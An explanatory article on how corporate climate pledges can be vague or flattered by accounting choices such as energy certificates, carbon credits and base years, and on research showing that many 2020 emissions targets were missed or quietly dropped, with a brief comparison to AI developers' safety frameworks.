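# Vague corporate climate and sustainability pledges, and what they suggest about AI safety commitments

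## What does a corporate climate pledge promise, and where can it be vague?

A corporate climate pledge is a company's public promise to cut the greenhouse gases it causes, or balance them out, by a future date. Most of these pledges are voluntary. Net Zero Tracker's *Net Zero Stocktake 2026*, a yearly count by four research organisations, found that 1,246 of the 1,957 large listed companies surveyed had a net zero target, up from 417 in 2020. Climate pledges are one kind of environmental, social and governance (ESG) promise. Others cover water, waste, working conditions and the make-up of boards.

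Most of what outsiders know about these targets comes from the companies themselves. The main source is CDP (formerly the Carbon Disclosure Project), a non-profit that asks companies every year to report their emissions, targets and progress.

### The parts of a target

Nearly all companies count emissions by the rules of the GHG Protocol, an initiative of the World Resources Institute, an environmental group, and the World Business Council for Sustainable Development, a business coalition. The rules sort emissions into three scopes. Scope 1 is what a company emits itself, from its boilers, furnaces and trucks. Scope 2 is what power stations and heating plants emit to make the energy it buys. Scope 3 is the rest of the value chain, from suppliers' factories to customers' use of the product, and has fifteen categories (Esty and de Arriba-Sellier, *Zeroing In On Net-Zero*). Scope 3 matters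 most in oil and gas, cars and aircraft, because the customers burn the fuel. ExxonMobil's 2022 net zero pledge covered only the company's own operations.

A target also needs a base year, the year against which the company measures its reduction. An absolute target is a cut in total emissions, and an intensity target is a cut in emissions per unit of output or revenue. GHG Protocol's corporate standard, *The Greenhouse Gas Protocol*, gives early examples of both. Alcoa, the aluminium producer, promised to emit 25% less in 2010 than in 1990, while Miller Brewing promised to cut its emissions per barrel by 18% between 2001 and 2006. Some companies also set an interim target. Johnson & Johnson aimed to be 4% below its 1990 level by 2005 and 7% below it by 2010.

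"Carbon neutral" and "net zero" both describe a balance between a company's emissions and the emissions avoided or removed to make up for them. People often use the terms interchangeably, but they usually differ in how a company reaches the balance. A carbon neutral company may keep emitting and buy carbon credits, which are tradable claims that someone else has avoided or removed a tonne of emissions elsewhere. A net zero company is supposed to cut its emissions as far as it can first, and then remove from the atmosphere whatever is left. The Science Based Targets initiative (SBTi), a non-profit that sets standards for corporate climate targets and validates them, includes this distinction in its rules. Its *Key Terms* defines net zero as reducing emissions in all three scopes to zero or a small residual level, and counterbalancing any residual emissions with durable removal and storage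 of carbon. Without such a standard, companies use the terms more loosely. Esty and de Arriba-Sellier found that many companies take carbon neutrality to cover scopes 1 and 2 only, and that offsets are "still very much present" in most net zero commitments too.

### Greenwashing and decoupling

Critics usually call a doubtful pledge greenwashing. Pedersen and Andersen (2023), in *Greenwashing*, define this as deliberately misleading people into a favourable opinion of an organisation's environmental performance, by anything from selective, vague claims to outright lies. Decoupling is a broader term, which sociologists of organisations have used since the 1970s for a gap between stated policy and actual practice, whether it comes from deception, incompetence, bad luck or conflicting demands. Pedersen and Andersen also describe a subtler kind of decoupling, in which a company does what it said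 it would do but the activity has little to do with its main business. For example, a fast-fashion company might run recycling schemes while its trade in cheap clothes continues unchanged.

A missed target is a case of decoupling, but calling it greenwashing requires separate proof of intent. When a pledge is so vague that an observer cannot tell what the company promised, the observer cannot measure the gap between promise and action either. Economists use the term "cheap talk" for statements that are easy to make and bind the speaker to little.

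### Four kinds of vagueness

The most visible kind of vagueness is an undefined term. "Carbon neutral", "climate neutral" and "sustainable" have no single agreed meaning, so two companies can publish the same pledge and commit to quite different things.

A pledge whose words are all clear can still be vague if it leaves out a parameter. For example, nobody can check "We will cut emissions by 30%" without a base year. *ClimateBERT-NetZero* (Schimanski, Bingler and colleagues, 2023), which trained a language model to find climate targets in text, gives a rough idea of how often this happens. Among the passages with reduction targets that were checked by hand, 97% contained an end year and 96% the size of the cut, but only 84% contained a base year. (The passages came from longer documents, so some of the missing years may have been on another page.) Gaps are more common in the detailed terms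 of a pledge. *Net Zero Stocktake 2025* (Straub, Smit and colleagues, 2025) found that almost a third of the companies it tracks allow themselves to use carbon credits to meet their net zero targets, and that 60% of those set no conditions, such as a maximum share. Many companies also limit their targets to carbon dioxide or leave out scope 3. A narrow target is clear if the company states its limits openly, but vague if the headline is "net zero" and the limits are in a footnote or not stated at all.

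A pledge can also state every number and still be vague, because the company can choose how to count its emissions. According to *The trillion-dollar question behind corporate net-zero pledges* (2026), a notice from IIASA, an international research institute in Austria, accounting flexibility alone can make a company's reported emissions vary by about a factor of two. That is as large as the effect of a promise to halve them. Two companies' figures may therefore not be comparable. This flexibility doesn't necessarily let a company halve its reported emissions by switching methods, since the GHG Protocol calls for recalculating the base year after a significant change of method.

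Finally, the wording of the commitment itself can be vague. Phrases such as "we aim to", "we aspire to" and "where feasible" keep a pledge's numbers but remove the obligation to reach them. Net Zero Tracker examined changes to the climate targets of the world's 50 largest listed companies, and "commitments reframed as aspirations" was one of the forms of retreat it looked for. It found that more of these companies were weakening or dropping targets than strengthening them. Conditions can be honest, though. A company cannot clean up a national power grid by itself, and a promise that ignores this may be less truthful than one that admits it. SBTi tries to make such hedges more specific by defining "best efforts" as carrying out every necessary action within the company's control or influence, and identifying and reporting the outside dependencies. Outsiders can check a condition that a company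 names in advance, unlike "where feasible".

### Rewriting "we aim to be carbon neutral"

The pledge "we aim to be carbon neutral" contains all four kinds. Suppose that a furniture maker publishes it in 2026, and that in 2025 the company emitted 40,000 tonnes in scope 1, 60,000 in scope 2 and 900,000 in scope 3.

The choice of scopes comes first because it determines how much of the company's emissions the rest of the pledge applies to. Scopes 1 and 2 cover 100,000 tonnes, and adding scope 3 brings the total to a million. The company might sensibly set separate targets, since it controls its own boilers' emissions but can only press its timber suppliers to cut theirs. Even a modest cut of a quarter in scope 3 would come to 225,000 tonnes, more than twice what its factories and their energy supply emit.

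Coverage means which sites and gases a pledge counts. The GHG Protocol advises companies to include only operations with reliable data, which is reasonable but lets them leave some emissions out of their targets. If a foreign plant emitting 30,000 tonnes is excluded, the company can move production there and reduce the emissions its target counts without reducing its total emissions. A pledge about "carbon" may also omit methane and the other greenhouse gases, which Esty and de Arriba-Sellier put at over a quarter of the world total.

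The size of a promised cut also depends on the base year. Say the company emitted 125,000 tonnes in scopes 1 and 2 in 2019, a busy year, and 100,000 tonnes in 2025. Halving from 2019 means reaching 62,500 tonnes, and 25,000 tonnes of that reduction happened before the company made its promise. Halving from 2025 means reaching 50,000 tonnes. SBTi removes this choice for near-term targets by requiring companies to use the most recent year with comprehensive data. Under a rolling base year, a company compares each year only with the one before. In a GHG Protocol example, a company that has promised to hold its emissions steady buys a rival whose emissions had been growing, and it keeps its promise under a rolling base year but breaks it under a fixed one. These rules may still change, because base-year recalculation, intensity metrics and target-setting guidance are all on the agenda in the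 GHG Protocol (2026) revision of its corporate standard.

The end year matters because warming depends on the total that accumulates in the air. If the company halves its 100,000 tonnes in a straight line by 2035 and then holds steady, it emits about 1.5 million tonnes between 2025 and 2050. If it takes until 2050 to reach the same cut, it emits nearly 1.9 million. A "carbon neutral" pledge does not commit the company to any particular cut, because it could emit 100,000 tonnes a year indefinitely and buy 100,000 credits a year.

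Suppose a chair maker that emits 100,000 tonnes a year pledges a 50% cut by 2035. The pledge could refer to total emissions (an absolute target) or to emissions per chair (an intensity target). If output grows by 60% over the decade, halving the total leaves 50,000 tonnes, while halving emissions per chair leaves 80,000, a fall of only a fifth. SC Johnson, the household products company, once gave both figures for a single target, and its 23% cut in intensity came to an 8% cut in absolute terms. Absolute targets also have a weakness, because a company can meet one by selling fewer chairs.

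How a company counts the 60,000 tonnes from purchased electricity depends on its accounting method. Location-based accounting uses the average emissions of the local grid. Market-based accounting uses the emissions of the power the company has contracted for or covered with energy certificates. Each certificate is a tradable record that a megawatt-hour of renewable power was generated somewhere. If the company buys enough certificates, its market-based figure for electricity drops to zero and its total drops to 40,000 tonnes. It can then report a 60% cut, which is better than its target, without changing anything in its factories.

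Credits raise a similar problem, because the company could reach 50,000 tonnes by cutting its emissions or by staying at 100,000 and subtracting 50,000 credits. The GHG Protocol recommends reporting a company's own emissions separately from any offsets, since a tonne offset may not be equivalent to a tonne emitted. Esty and de Arriba-Sellier report that fewer than 5% of offsets have demonstrably removed carbon dioxide from the atmosphere.

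Milestones commit a company to cuts before the final year of its pledge. Without them, the furniture maker could change nothing until 2034, halve its emissions in 2035 and still keep its pledge. It would have emitted a third more over the decade than if it had cut steadily. A limit of 75,000 tonnes for 2030 would let outsiders check its progress while the managers who signed the pledge may still be there. But milestones can easily disappear. Among the 30 largest food and agriculture companies, Straub and colleagues found that ten targets due before 2030 disappeared in the first half of 2025 and no new ones were added.

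The company also needs to report its progress, publishing the same figures on the same basis every year and preferably paying for assurance, an outside check of the reported data. Validation, by contrast, checks the target against a standard when the company sets it, so it cannot show whether the company later kept its promise. Without a report in the final year, a target may count as neither achieved nor failed, and researchers call it "disappeared".

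With all this fixed, and "aim to" replaced by "will", the pledge might read:

> We will cut greenhouse gas emissions from all our sites and the energy they buy (scopes 1 and 2) from 100,000 tonnes in 2025 to 75,000 tonnes by 2030 and 50,000 tonnes by 2035. We will also cut scope 3 emissions by a quarter, from 900,000 tonnes to 675,000 tonnes, by 2035. We calculate emissions from electricity using the local grid average and use no carbon credits. We will publish our progress every year, with outside assurance.

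The new version drops the words "carbon neutral" and would make a weaker advertisement, but it has what researchers call specificity. It states what the company will do, by how much, by when, what the pledge covers, and how the company will measure the result. A specific pledge can still be unambitious. In the early 2000s, BP had a quite precise target of holding its net emissions at the 1990 level through 2012, which required no cut below that level.

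### How researchers tell whether a pledge made a difference

If companies with precise pledges cut their emissions more than others, the pledges may have caused the cuts. But companies that already planned to cut, or could do so cheaply, may have been more willing to make precise pledges. This selection effect can make pledges look more effective than they are, and it is a concern in nearly all research on voluntary promises because nobody assigns pledges to companies at random.

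A common remedy is difference-in-differences, which compares changes instead of levels. Suppose a group of companies emits an average of 80,000 tonnes each before pledging and 68,000 five years later, while a group that makes no pledge goes from 100,000 to 95,000. The pledgers end up emitting 27,000 tonnes less than the others, but 20,000 of that gap was there at the start. Their emissions fell by 12,000 tonnes and the others' fell by 5,000, so the pledge might explain the 7,000-tonne difference.

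The pledge might explain the difference between the two groups, but only if both would have changed by the same amount without it. Researchers test this assumption by checking whether the groups moved in parallel in earlier years. The test helps, but it cannot detect cases where a company decided to scrap its coal boiler and announced a target in the same month.

Developers of the most capable AI models have also made public promises that outsiders find hard to check. Many have published a frontier AI safety framework, which sets out the risks the developer will test its models for and what it will do if it finds them. The first of these frameworks appeared in 2023. Climate pledges are decades older and many have passed their deadlines, so researchers study them for evidence of how wording and outside checks affect whether companies keep voluntary promises.

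## How much can a company's emissions figures change with the way they are counted?

A company can meet a target that has a number, a base year and a deadline without changing its actual emissions much, because the accounting rules allow several choices about how to count them. The furniture maker is again the example, with emissions of 40,000 tonnes in scope 1, 60,000 in scope 2 and 900,000 in scope 3. None of the choices below involves fraud, and some are fairer in certain circumstances.

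### Energy certificates

Certificates that cover 45,000 of the company's 60,000 tonnes of scope 2 emissions reduce its market-based scope 2 figure to 15,000 tonnes. Its total for scopes 1 and 2 falls from 100,000 tonnes to 55,000, a 45% cut with no physical change.

The certificates would cost the furniture maker far less than the electricity. On a grid that emits 0.4 tonnes per megawatt-hour, 45,000 tonnes come from generating 112,500 megawatt-hours. Langer and Brander (2024), who research energy systems and carbon accounting, found that almost all the certificates in their German data cost less than €3 per megawatt-hour. At that price the furniture maker would pay less than €340,000, or under €7.50 a tonne. The electricity would cost nearly €8 million at the 2024 German wholesale price of about €70 per megawatt-hour.

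These are unbundled certificates, which a company buys separately from the power. A company can instead sign a power purchase agreement, a contract to buy electricity and its certificates from a particular wind or solar farm for ten years or more. The guaranteed income can help a developer borrow the money to build the farm, so the contract may add renewable power that would not otherwise exist. Unbundled certificates often come from plants that have run for decades. Of the certificates that suppliers used in Germany in 2017, 47% came from Norway, 90% from hydropower and 83% from plants more than 20 years old. Buying certificates from an old Norwegian dam adds little renewable power, because the dam produces about the same amount whether or not a furniture maker abroad pays its owner an extra €3.

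Langer and Brander illustrate the difference with a company that uses 200 megawatt-hours on a grid emitting one tonne per megawatt-hour. Its location-based figure is 200 tonnes. It then signs an agreement for 100 megawatt-hours from a new plant, which lowers the grid's average to 0.89, and its location-based figure falls to 178 tonnes. When it also buys certificates for 50 megawatt-hours from existing plants, the location-based figure stays at 178. In the market-based figure, both purchases count in full, and the company has to report emissions on only the remaining 50 megawatt-hours. (It multiplies those by the residual mix, the average for power that nobody has claimed, which is dirtier than the grid as a whole.)

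Since 2015 the GHG Protocol has required companies to publish both figures wherever contract data exist, so a careful reader could find the furniture maker's unchanged 100,000 tonnes next to its 55,000. But the company can measure progress toward its target with the market-based figure, which is also the one likely to appear in its headline.

### How much of the reported cut came from certificates?

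In a 2022 paper in *Nature Climate Change*, Bjørn, Matthews and colleagues added up the emissions from purchased energy of 115 companies whose targets SBTi had approved. The companies together reported a 31% cut between 2015 and 2019. That is nearly 8% a year, well above the 4.2% a year that SBTi treated as the minimum for limiting warming to 1.5°C. When the researchers excluded unbundled certificates but still counted power purchase agreements, the cut shrank by about two thirds, to about 10%. That is 2.5% a year, which barely fits a path to well below 2°C. Most of the remaining cut came from grids becoming cleaner, and the companies cancelled some of that gain by using more electricity. Certificates contributed to the reported cuts of 89% of the companies.

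*Companies' Climate Goals in Jeopardy from Flawed Energy Credits* (Gillenwater, 2022) reproduces a Bloomberg report on the study. Of 77 certificate buyers that seemed to be on track for 1.5°C, only 38 may actually have been. The researchers also estimated that 42% of the scope 2 cuts the companies had pledged would not be real unless the accounting changed.

The 10% figure depends on the researchers' assumption that unbundled certificates have no effect on emissions. Earlier studies supported this assumption, finding certificate prices too low and uncertain to influence investment. If some of the certificates did help new plants to get built, the true cut lies somewhere between 10% and 31%. Langer and Brander cite estimates that British certificate prices rose from about £0.20 per megawatt-hour before 2019 to £4 or even £7 a few years later. They still doubt that higher prices lead to many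 more new plants. Onshore wind has been cheaper than gas since 2011 and large solar farms since 2015, so developers would build many new plants anyway and keep the certificate income as extra profit.

A follow-up study, *Up to half of companies would be behind on their climate targets* (Bjørn, Lund and Brander, 2025), found a smaller effect on companies' combined emissions. It recalculated the figures of 206 companies, counting certificates only if they came from a nearby, fairly new plant through a power purchase agreement. The companies' combined emissions cut, from a base year that was typically 2019 to 2022, fell from 21% to 17%. One likely reason for the modest change is that many of these companies were already buying certificates in their base year, so the stricter rules raise the starting figure as well as the final one. The share of companies behind schedule on their targets changed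 much more, rising from 28% to 50%. A few companies looked better under the stricter rules because they had replaced doubtful certificates with ones that would still count.

### The case for certificates

Center for Resource Solutions (2026) gives the best-developed defence of the market-based method. The American non-profit runs a certification programme for renewable energy, so it has a stake in the outcome. It argues that nobody can know which generator's electricity reaches which factory on a shared grid, and that contracts and certificates are the legally recognised way to settle who bought the renewable share. The market-based method records those purchases. Without it, the non-profit argues, a company that pays for wind power would report the same emissions as a neighbour that does not, and buyers would lose a way to influence suppliers. A company might also count the clean power on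 its local grid as its own when someone else has already bought the right to claim it.

Defenders also dispute the claim that certificates do nothing. Eric O'Shaughnessy's report for Center for Resource Solutions concluded that common financial models underestimate how much certificates influence projects. It was based on interviews with people in the renewable energy market in 2023 and with four large developers in 2024. Four developers is a small sample, and although developers know their own financing better than academics do, they also earn money from certificates.

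The main argument about contracts does not really contradict Bjørn and colleagues. A market-based figure can accurately record what a company bought and still be a poor measure of whether its emissions fell. This becomes a problem when a company uses the figure to support a promise to reduce emissions, such as "we will cut our emissions by 45%".

When the 2022 study came out, SBTi acknowledged the concern about certificates. It said that the problem went beyond its own standard and that revised accounting rules would be the best solution, but left open a change to its own criteria. Some large buyers already favored other ways of getting renewable power. JPMorgan Chase, which called its operations carbon neutral, wanted 70% of its renewable power to come from long-term agreements or on-site generation by 2025, up from about 20% in 2021. Cisco bought nearly a million certificates in the United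 States in 2020, but its sustainability chief said in 2022 that the company preferred long-term contracts that add new capacity.

Even perfect certificates would affect only scope 2 emissions. Holder (2026) reported that Amazon matched its global energy use with clean power while its total emissions still rose (*How Amazon matched its global energy use with clean power*).

### Estimated scope 3 emissions

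For most companies, scope 3 is the largest and least certain part of the total. The GHG Protocol's corporate standard makes reporting it optional. Companies that follow the separate scope 3 standard have to account for all of it, but CSR Reporters, a news site on corporate responsibility, points out that this standard sets no numerical minimum.

The furniture maker could leave out a category, such as its customers' discarded furniture. If that accounts for 100,000 of the 900,000 tonnes, the total falls by 11%. The company could also change how it estimates the rest. Companies that lack data from their suppliers often use spend-based estimates, which multiply the money they spent by an average emissions figure for the industry. If the furniture maker spends €150 million a year on timber, at an average of 2 kilograms of emissions per euro, its estimate is 300,000 tonnes. If it negotiates a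 10% discount on the same timber, the estimate falls by 30,000 tonnes, which is three quarters of what its own boilers and trucks emit. If it instead pays 10% more to a sawmill that dries its wood with clean energy, the estimate rises by 30,000 tonnes, although real emissions have fallen.

Direct data from suppliers would fix this, but small sawmills rarely have any, and a rough estimate still shows the company where most of its emissions are. But rough estimates make it hard for outsiders to compare companies. Sustainability Online's *Why corporate definitions of Scope 3 emissions differ* (2026) warns investors that two companies in the same sector with similar operations can report different scope 3 totals.

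### Peak years, growing revenue and sold factories

If a company measures a target from a year when its emissions were high, it can have made most of the promised cut before setting the target. If the furniture maker's scope 1 and 2 emissions peaked at 120,000 tonnes a few years ago, a 25% cut from the peak is only a 10% cut from today's 100,000. Cisco set a goal in 2017 to bring scope 1 and 2 emissions 60% below their 2007 level by 2022, so any reductions from the decade before counted towards it. An old base year can also be fair, because it gives companies credit for cutting emissions early.

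A rolling base year has the opposite problem, because it hides growth. If emissions rise from 100,000 tonnes to 130,000 and then fall to 123,500 the next year, the company can announce a 5% cut while emitting nearly a quarter more than when it started. Cruz (2026), in *How AI quietly rewrote Big Tech's climate promises*, a blog post for a company that sells green-computing services, accuses the largest cloud providers of replacing baselines with year-over-year comparisons. Cruz writes that, by the companies' own data, Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Meta are emitting roughly 60 to 80% more than around the time they made their pledges.

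An intensity target limits emissions per unit of revenue or output, so a company can meet it by cutting emissions or by increasing revenue or output. If emissions grow by a fraction *e* and revenue by a fraction *r*, emissions per euro change by (1 + *e*) / (1 + *r*) − 1. For example, if a company doubles its revenue while its emissions rise 40%, from 100,000 to 140,000 tonnes a year, its emissions per euro fall by 30%. Inflation can also lower this figure. If the company sells the same chairs with the same emissions but charges 20% more, its emissions per euro fall by 17%. Its emissions per chair stay the same, so price rises don't help it meet a target based on physical output. Intensity may still be more informative than total emissions for a fast-growing firm that takes business from rivals that emit more per unit.

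A company also has to decide which operations to count as its own. The GHG Protocol's corporate standard lets it count either its ownership share of each operation's emissions or all the emissions from operations it controls. Suppose the furniture maker owns 30% of a panel factory that emits 50,000 tonnes, and a partner runs the factory. Counting by ownership share, the furniture maker adds 15,000 tonnes to its total. Counting by operational control, it adds nothing, but it would add all 50,000 tonnes if it ran the factory itself.

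A company can also lower its reported emissions by selling a plant. If a company with scope 1 and 2 emissions of 100,000 tonnes sells a site that emits 30,000, its total falls to 70,000, but the site goes on emitting under its new owner. After a significant sale, the corporate standard requires the company to recalculate its base year without the plant, so the starting figure drops by the same amount and the apparent cut disappears. But the company decides how large a change counts as significant. Outsourcing similarly moves emissions from scopes 1 and 2 to scope 3, which the target may not cover. GHG Protocol (2025) has published working drafts for parts of the corporate standard, including the boundary rules.

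### Carbon credits

A company can lower its remaining total by buying carbon credits. Project developers calculate how many credits they can sell by comparing what happens with a baseline, a forecast of what would have happened without the project. Nobody can observe what would have happened, and developers earn more if the baseline is high. Suppose a developer forecasts that loggers would clear 1,000 hectares of a forest without the project, and they clear 600. The developer sells credits for 400 hectares. If similar forests nearby, with no project, lost 650 hectares for every 1,000 forecast, the project saved only 50 hectares, and seven out of eight credits represent no avoided clearing.

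Researchers test credits by making that comparison with unprotected forests, or with households, factories and power plants outside a scheme. *Systematic assessment of the achieved emission reductions of carbon crediting projects* (Probst et al., 2024) pooled 14 such studies of 2,346 projects with 51 studies of similar measures that earned no credits. It estimated that less than 16% of the credits from these projects represented real reductions. The share was 68% for destroying HFC-23, a potent greenhouse gas that refrigerant factories produce as a by-product, 25% for preventing deforestation and 11% for efficient cooking stoves. It found no statistically significant reductions for wind farms or improved forest management.

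Their sample covered about a fifth of all the credits issued up to that point, almost a billion tonnes' worth. The projects were older ones, and newer credits under tighter rules may do better. The 16% is also an average, so it is a poor guide to any one credit, and a buyer who chooses carefully could do much better. It includes avoided emissions as well as removals, while Esty and de Arriba-Sellier's figure of less than 5% covers removals alone.

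Companies also have little guidance on how to treat credits in their financial accounts. The accountancy body ACCA and the University of Glasgow reviewed 300 companies' annual reports and found that those trading credits and emissions allowances were largely making up their own accounting rules, according to Eco-Business' *Carbon accounting's missing standard*.

### Several choices at once

A company can combine these choices. In the table below, the furniture maker's emissions peaked at 120,000 tonnes, in a year when it bought no certificates. Its revenue has grown from €400 million to €500 million since then. Its location-based emissions today are 100,000 tonnes in every row.

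| How the company counts scopes 1 and 2 | Starting figure | Latest figure | Reported cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location-based, from 2025 | 100,000 t | 100,000 t | 0% |
| With certificates for 45,000 t | 100,000 t | 55,000 t | 45% |
| With certificates, from the peak year | 120,000 t | 55,000 t | 54% |
| The same, per €1 million of revenue | 300 t | 110 t | 63% |
| With certificates and 55,000 credits | 120,000 t | 0 t | 100% ("carbon neutral") |

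If only 16% of the credits in the last row represented real emissions reductions, they would account for 8,800 tonnes. The only change in the company's own operations and on its grid was a 17% fall in emissions, from 120,000 tonnes to 100,000. IIASA's estimate that accounting choices can change a company's reported emissions by a factor of two looks reasonable beside these numbers, and even cautious if credits are counted.

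### The revision of the GHG Protocol

The GHG Protocol has been rewriting its rules since 2022, and the most contested proposal concerns certificates. A company can currently match its electricity use with certificates over a whole year, so solar certificates from June can cover a factory's use on a December night. The draft would require large organisations to match their use hour by hour, with certificates from plants that could plausibly deliver power to them.

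Hourly matching would change the furniture maker's figures a lot. Suppose its factories use electricity at a steady rate around the clock, and its certificates cover 75% of that use but all come from solar farms that produce for eight hours a day. The solar power would more than cover its use during those eight hours and none of it during the other sixteen, so the company could claim 33% of its electricity as renewable instead of 75%. Its market-based scope 2 figure would be 40,000 tonnes instead of 15,000, and its 45% cut would shrink to 20%.

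Langer and Brander reviewed modelling studies that compared annual with hourly matching. Most of the studies found significant emissions cuts only when the matching was hourly, and all of them assumed that buyers used only new, local plants. The studies simulated power systems, and their results depend on assumptions about policy and the mix of plants.

GHG Protocol's *Scope 2 Public Consultation Feedback Summary* (2026) covers nearly 1,100 responses from 56 countries, received between October 2025 and January 2026. Support for hourly matching was low, especially among companies and industry groups, and in the Americas and East and South-East Asia. Reporting programmes and data providers were more favourable, while campaign groups and academics were split. Deliverability had more support than hourly matching. Companies and industry groups mostly opposed it, but supporters outnumbered opponents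 among campaign groups, governments, academics and consultants. Companies, industry groups and consultants sent 62% of the responses, so the totals do not represent all interested parties equally.

Opponents of the change argued, as the Center for Resource Solutions does, that the market-based method records purchases and so needs no physical link to a power plant. They also argued that hourly data are hard to get in many places, that the audits would cost money, and that companies facing a stricter rule might stop buying clean power voluntarily. Supporters replied that a company's claim should reflect when and where it used electricity, and that looser rules don't direct money to new plants. Some wanted to go further and allow claims only from recently built projects. The draft tried to satisfy both sides by exempting most organisations and protecting existing long-term contracts. Those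 measures were popular, but some supporters thought they would weaken the rule, and some opponents thought the rule would still be too burdensome.

Some companies are already moving toward matching their electricity use with clean energy hour by hour. *A smarter way to track and buy clean energy* (Stauffer, 2026) describes how Google tracks its clean energy with certificates that record the hour of generation. *Climate Group launches 24/7 Carbon Free Coalition* (BusinessGreen, 2026) reports that global businesses have joined a group promoting carbon-free electricity at all hours. SBTi will require major energy users to disclose how well their clean energy matches their use each hour, according to *New climate standards could expose gaps in corporate ‘100% renewable’ tariffs* (Wright, 2026).

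In July 2026 the GHG Protocol's standards board left open whether to adopt hourly matching. It asked its technical group to work on several market-based approaches side by side, reflecting the different views of how buying electricity cuts emissions. This may be the only way to get agreement, but unless every company has to publish the same set of figures, it could also give companies one more method to choose from. Proposed changes to the location-based method would require companies to use the most precise emissions data that are free and public. Many respondents expected this to improve accuracy, but most thought the cost of preparing the figures could still be high.

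The draft for scope 3 is less advanced. GHG Protocol (2026) released working text in March and warned that it could still change. According to Terrascope, a carbon-accounting software company, an inventory that follows the rules would have to include scope 3. Companies would also have to cover at least 95% of their required scope 3 emissions. Leggieri, in *What The GHG Protocol Scope 3 Revisions Mean For Businesses*, adds that they would have to separate figures by type of data, so that readers could tell a spend-based estimate from a supplier's measurement. This would reveal the timber discount in the furniture maker's accounts. The company could still leave out 5% of its 900,000 tonnes, which is 45,000 tonnes and more than its whole scope 1. The proposals have not yet been opened to formal public comment, so there is no count of who is for and against them.

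A third part of the revision covers carbon credits and other market instruments. GHG Protocol's white paper *Actions and Market Instruments* (2026) describes a system in which a company would report its physical emissions, its market-based emissions and the effects of its climate projects in three separate statements, without subtracting one from another. ClimeCo, a company that works in carbon markets, notes that the GHG Protocol has not settled how these instruments would count towards targets. Early feedback showed strong support for separate statements. IETA (2026), the carbon-market trade association, told the GHG Protocol that it "strongly believes in the role of carbon markets" and wants reporting to recognise good projects. If a company now subtracts credits from its total, separate statements would show the 55,000 tonnes.

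Accounting Today's *Dispute over counting forest carbon roils global standard-setter* (2026) reports that a scientist resigned from the World Resources Institute, one of the two organisations behind the GHG Protocol, amid an internal dispute over how to count forest carbon. The method chosen could change a timber buyer's scope 3 figure substantially.

In July 2026, GHG Protocol (2026) announced that it would merge its corporate standards with ISO 14064-1, the equivalent standard from the International Organization for Standardization. It plans to publish a full draft for comment in the second quarter of 2027 and the final text in the last quarter of 2028. The present rules apply until then, so companies with 2030 targets will have counted most of the decade's emissions under them.

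## Do companies meet the emissions targets they set?

The first large batch of corporate emissions targets came due in 2020. *Limited accountability and awareness of corporate emissions target outcomes* (Jiang, Kim and Lu, 2025) followed 1,041 companies with targets for that year. Of these, 633 (61%) reported meeting their target, 88 (8.5%) reported missing it, and 320 (31%) had stopped reporting on it. Together the companies produced about 2.5 billion tonnes of direct (scope 1) emissions in 2020, roughly 5% of the world's emissions.

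Most research on corporate emissions targets measures progress before the deadline, so researchers have to guess whether companies that are behind will catch up. After the deadline, they can see which companies met their targets, which missed them, and which stopped reporting on them.

### How the researchers sorted the companies

Jiang and colleagues studied the main targets that companies reported in CDP's yearly questionnaire. They included a target only if it ran for more than three years and covered more than 80% of the company's scope 1 or scope 2 emissions, and they left out scope 3. On average, the qualifying targets covered 98% of the relevant emissions, and companies promised to cut them by 24%.

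A target counted as achieved if the company's latest report on it listed it as 100% complete or "achieved", which could happen before 2020. It counted as failed if the company still reported on it in the 2021 questionnaire, which covered 2020, but had not met it. It counted as disappeared if it was still unmet when the company last reported on it, before 2021. For example, a company might announce a target in 2016, report its progress for two years and leave it out from 2019 on, while still answering CDP's other questions.

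Some of these rules make the results look better than they are. The researchers removed companies that had stopped answering CDP, because outside business events probably explained most of those cases. But a few of these companies may have had bad news to hide. The researchers also counted a company as disappeared only if none of its targets had been achieved or failed, so a company that met its scope 2 target and stopped reporting on scope 1 would be among the 633.

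### Would the disappeared targets have been met?

Columbia News Service's *How Companies are Shifting Climate Goalposts and Evading Accountability* (2025) examined whether companies that stopped mentioning a target had reached it anyway, using the emissions many of them still reported. It checked only absolute targets, because the researchers lacked the output and revenue figures needed to check intensity targets. Of the 117 companies left, 63% would have missed their targets.

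That is about 74 companies, nearly as many as the 88 that reported a failure. If the same share applied to all 320, about 290 of the 1,041 companies missed their targets, or 28% rather than the reported 8.5%. This estimate is rough because companies may have done better or worse on intensity targets, but it is probably more accurate than the reported figure.

The other 37% had stopped mentioning their targets. Jiang and colleagues think some of these companies quietly removed a target they expected to miss, while others replaced theirs with a more ambitious target for a later year. They found no significant difference between this group's emissions cuts and those of the companies that achieved their targets, although this group had more often been behind schedule in earlier years. The pandemic explains few of the disappearances, since only 15% of these companies dropped their targets in 2020.

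The Finnish airline Finnair announced in 2017 that it would cut its emissions intensity by about 17% between 2013 and 2020. Its 2020 financial statements did not mention this target, so readers could not learn from them whether Finnair had met it. By then the airline had set two more ambitious targets, to roughly halve its emissions by 2025 and to reach net zero by 2045.

Outsiders cannot look up most other cases. The researchers' data agreement with CDP bars them from naming the 320 companies, and CDP has removed the search function that let the public read a small number of companies' answers.

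### How many failures became public?

Jiang and colleagues searched for press releases and news stories about the outcomes of the targets.

| | Achieved | Failed | Disappeared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies | 633 | 88 | 320 |
| Issued a press release about the outcome | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| Received news coverage of the outcome | 48 | 3 | 0 |

The researchers also found sustainability reports for 78 of the 88 companies that missed their targets. Only 26 of the reports acknowledged the miss, and 16 of those did so in plain words such as "failed" or "missed". In the other 10, readers had to compare the target with the result themselves.

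Journalists seem to have relied on what companies told them. Every company that issued a press release about its success got news coverage, and the companies had openly admitted all three failures that made the news. The researchers searched for keywords in headlines, so they would have missed a failure mentioned only in the body of an article. They also found that more companies made the news when they announced their 2020 targets (89) than when the targets fell due (51).

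Sustainability reports may also be becoming less common. The *2026 State of Corporate Sustainability Disclosure Report* (2026) found that sustainability reporting by S&P 500 companies fell by 6.8 percentage points, the first drop in four years of tracking.

### Did companies pay a price for missing?

When a company misses an earnings target, its share price tends to fall, press coverage turns negative, and the chief executive may lose a bonus or the job. Jiang and colleagues looked for similar effects after missed emissions targets and found almost none.

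They measured share prices and trading volumes over three days around the release of the CDP data, the companies' own reports and the news stories. They also used a difference-in-differences analysis to compare companies that missed their targets with companies that met them on three outcomes: environmental shareholder proposals (in the United States only), the tone of environmental news about each company, and its environmental scores from the rating agencies MSCI and Asset4. None of these got significantly worse for the companies that missed their targets.

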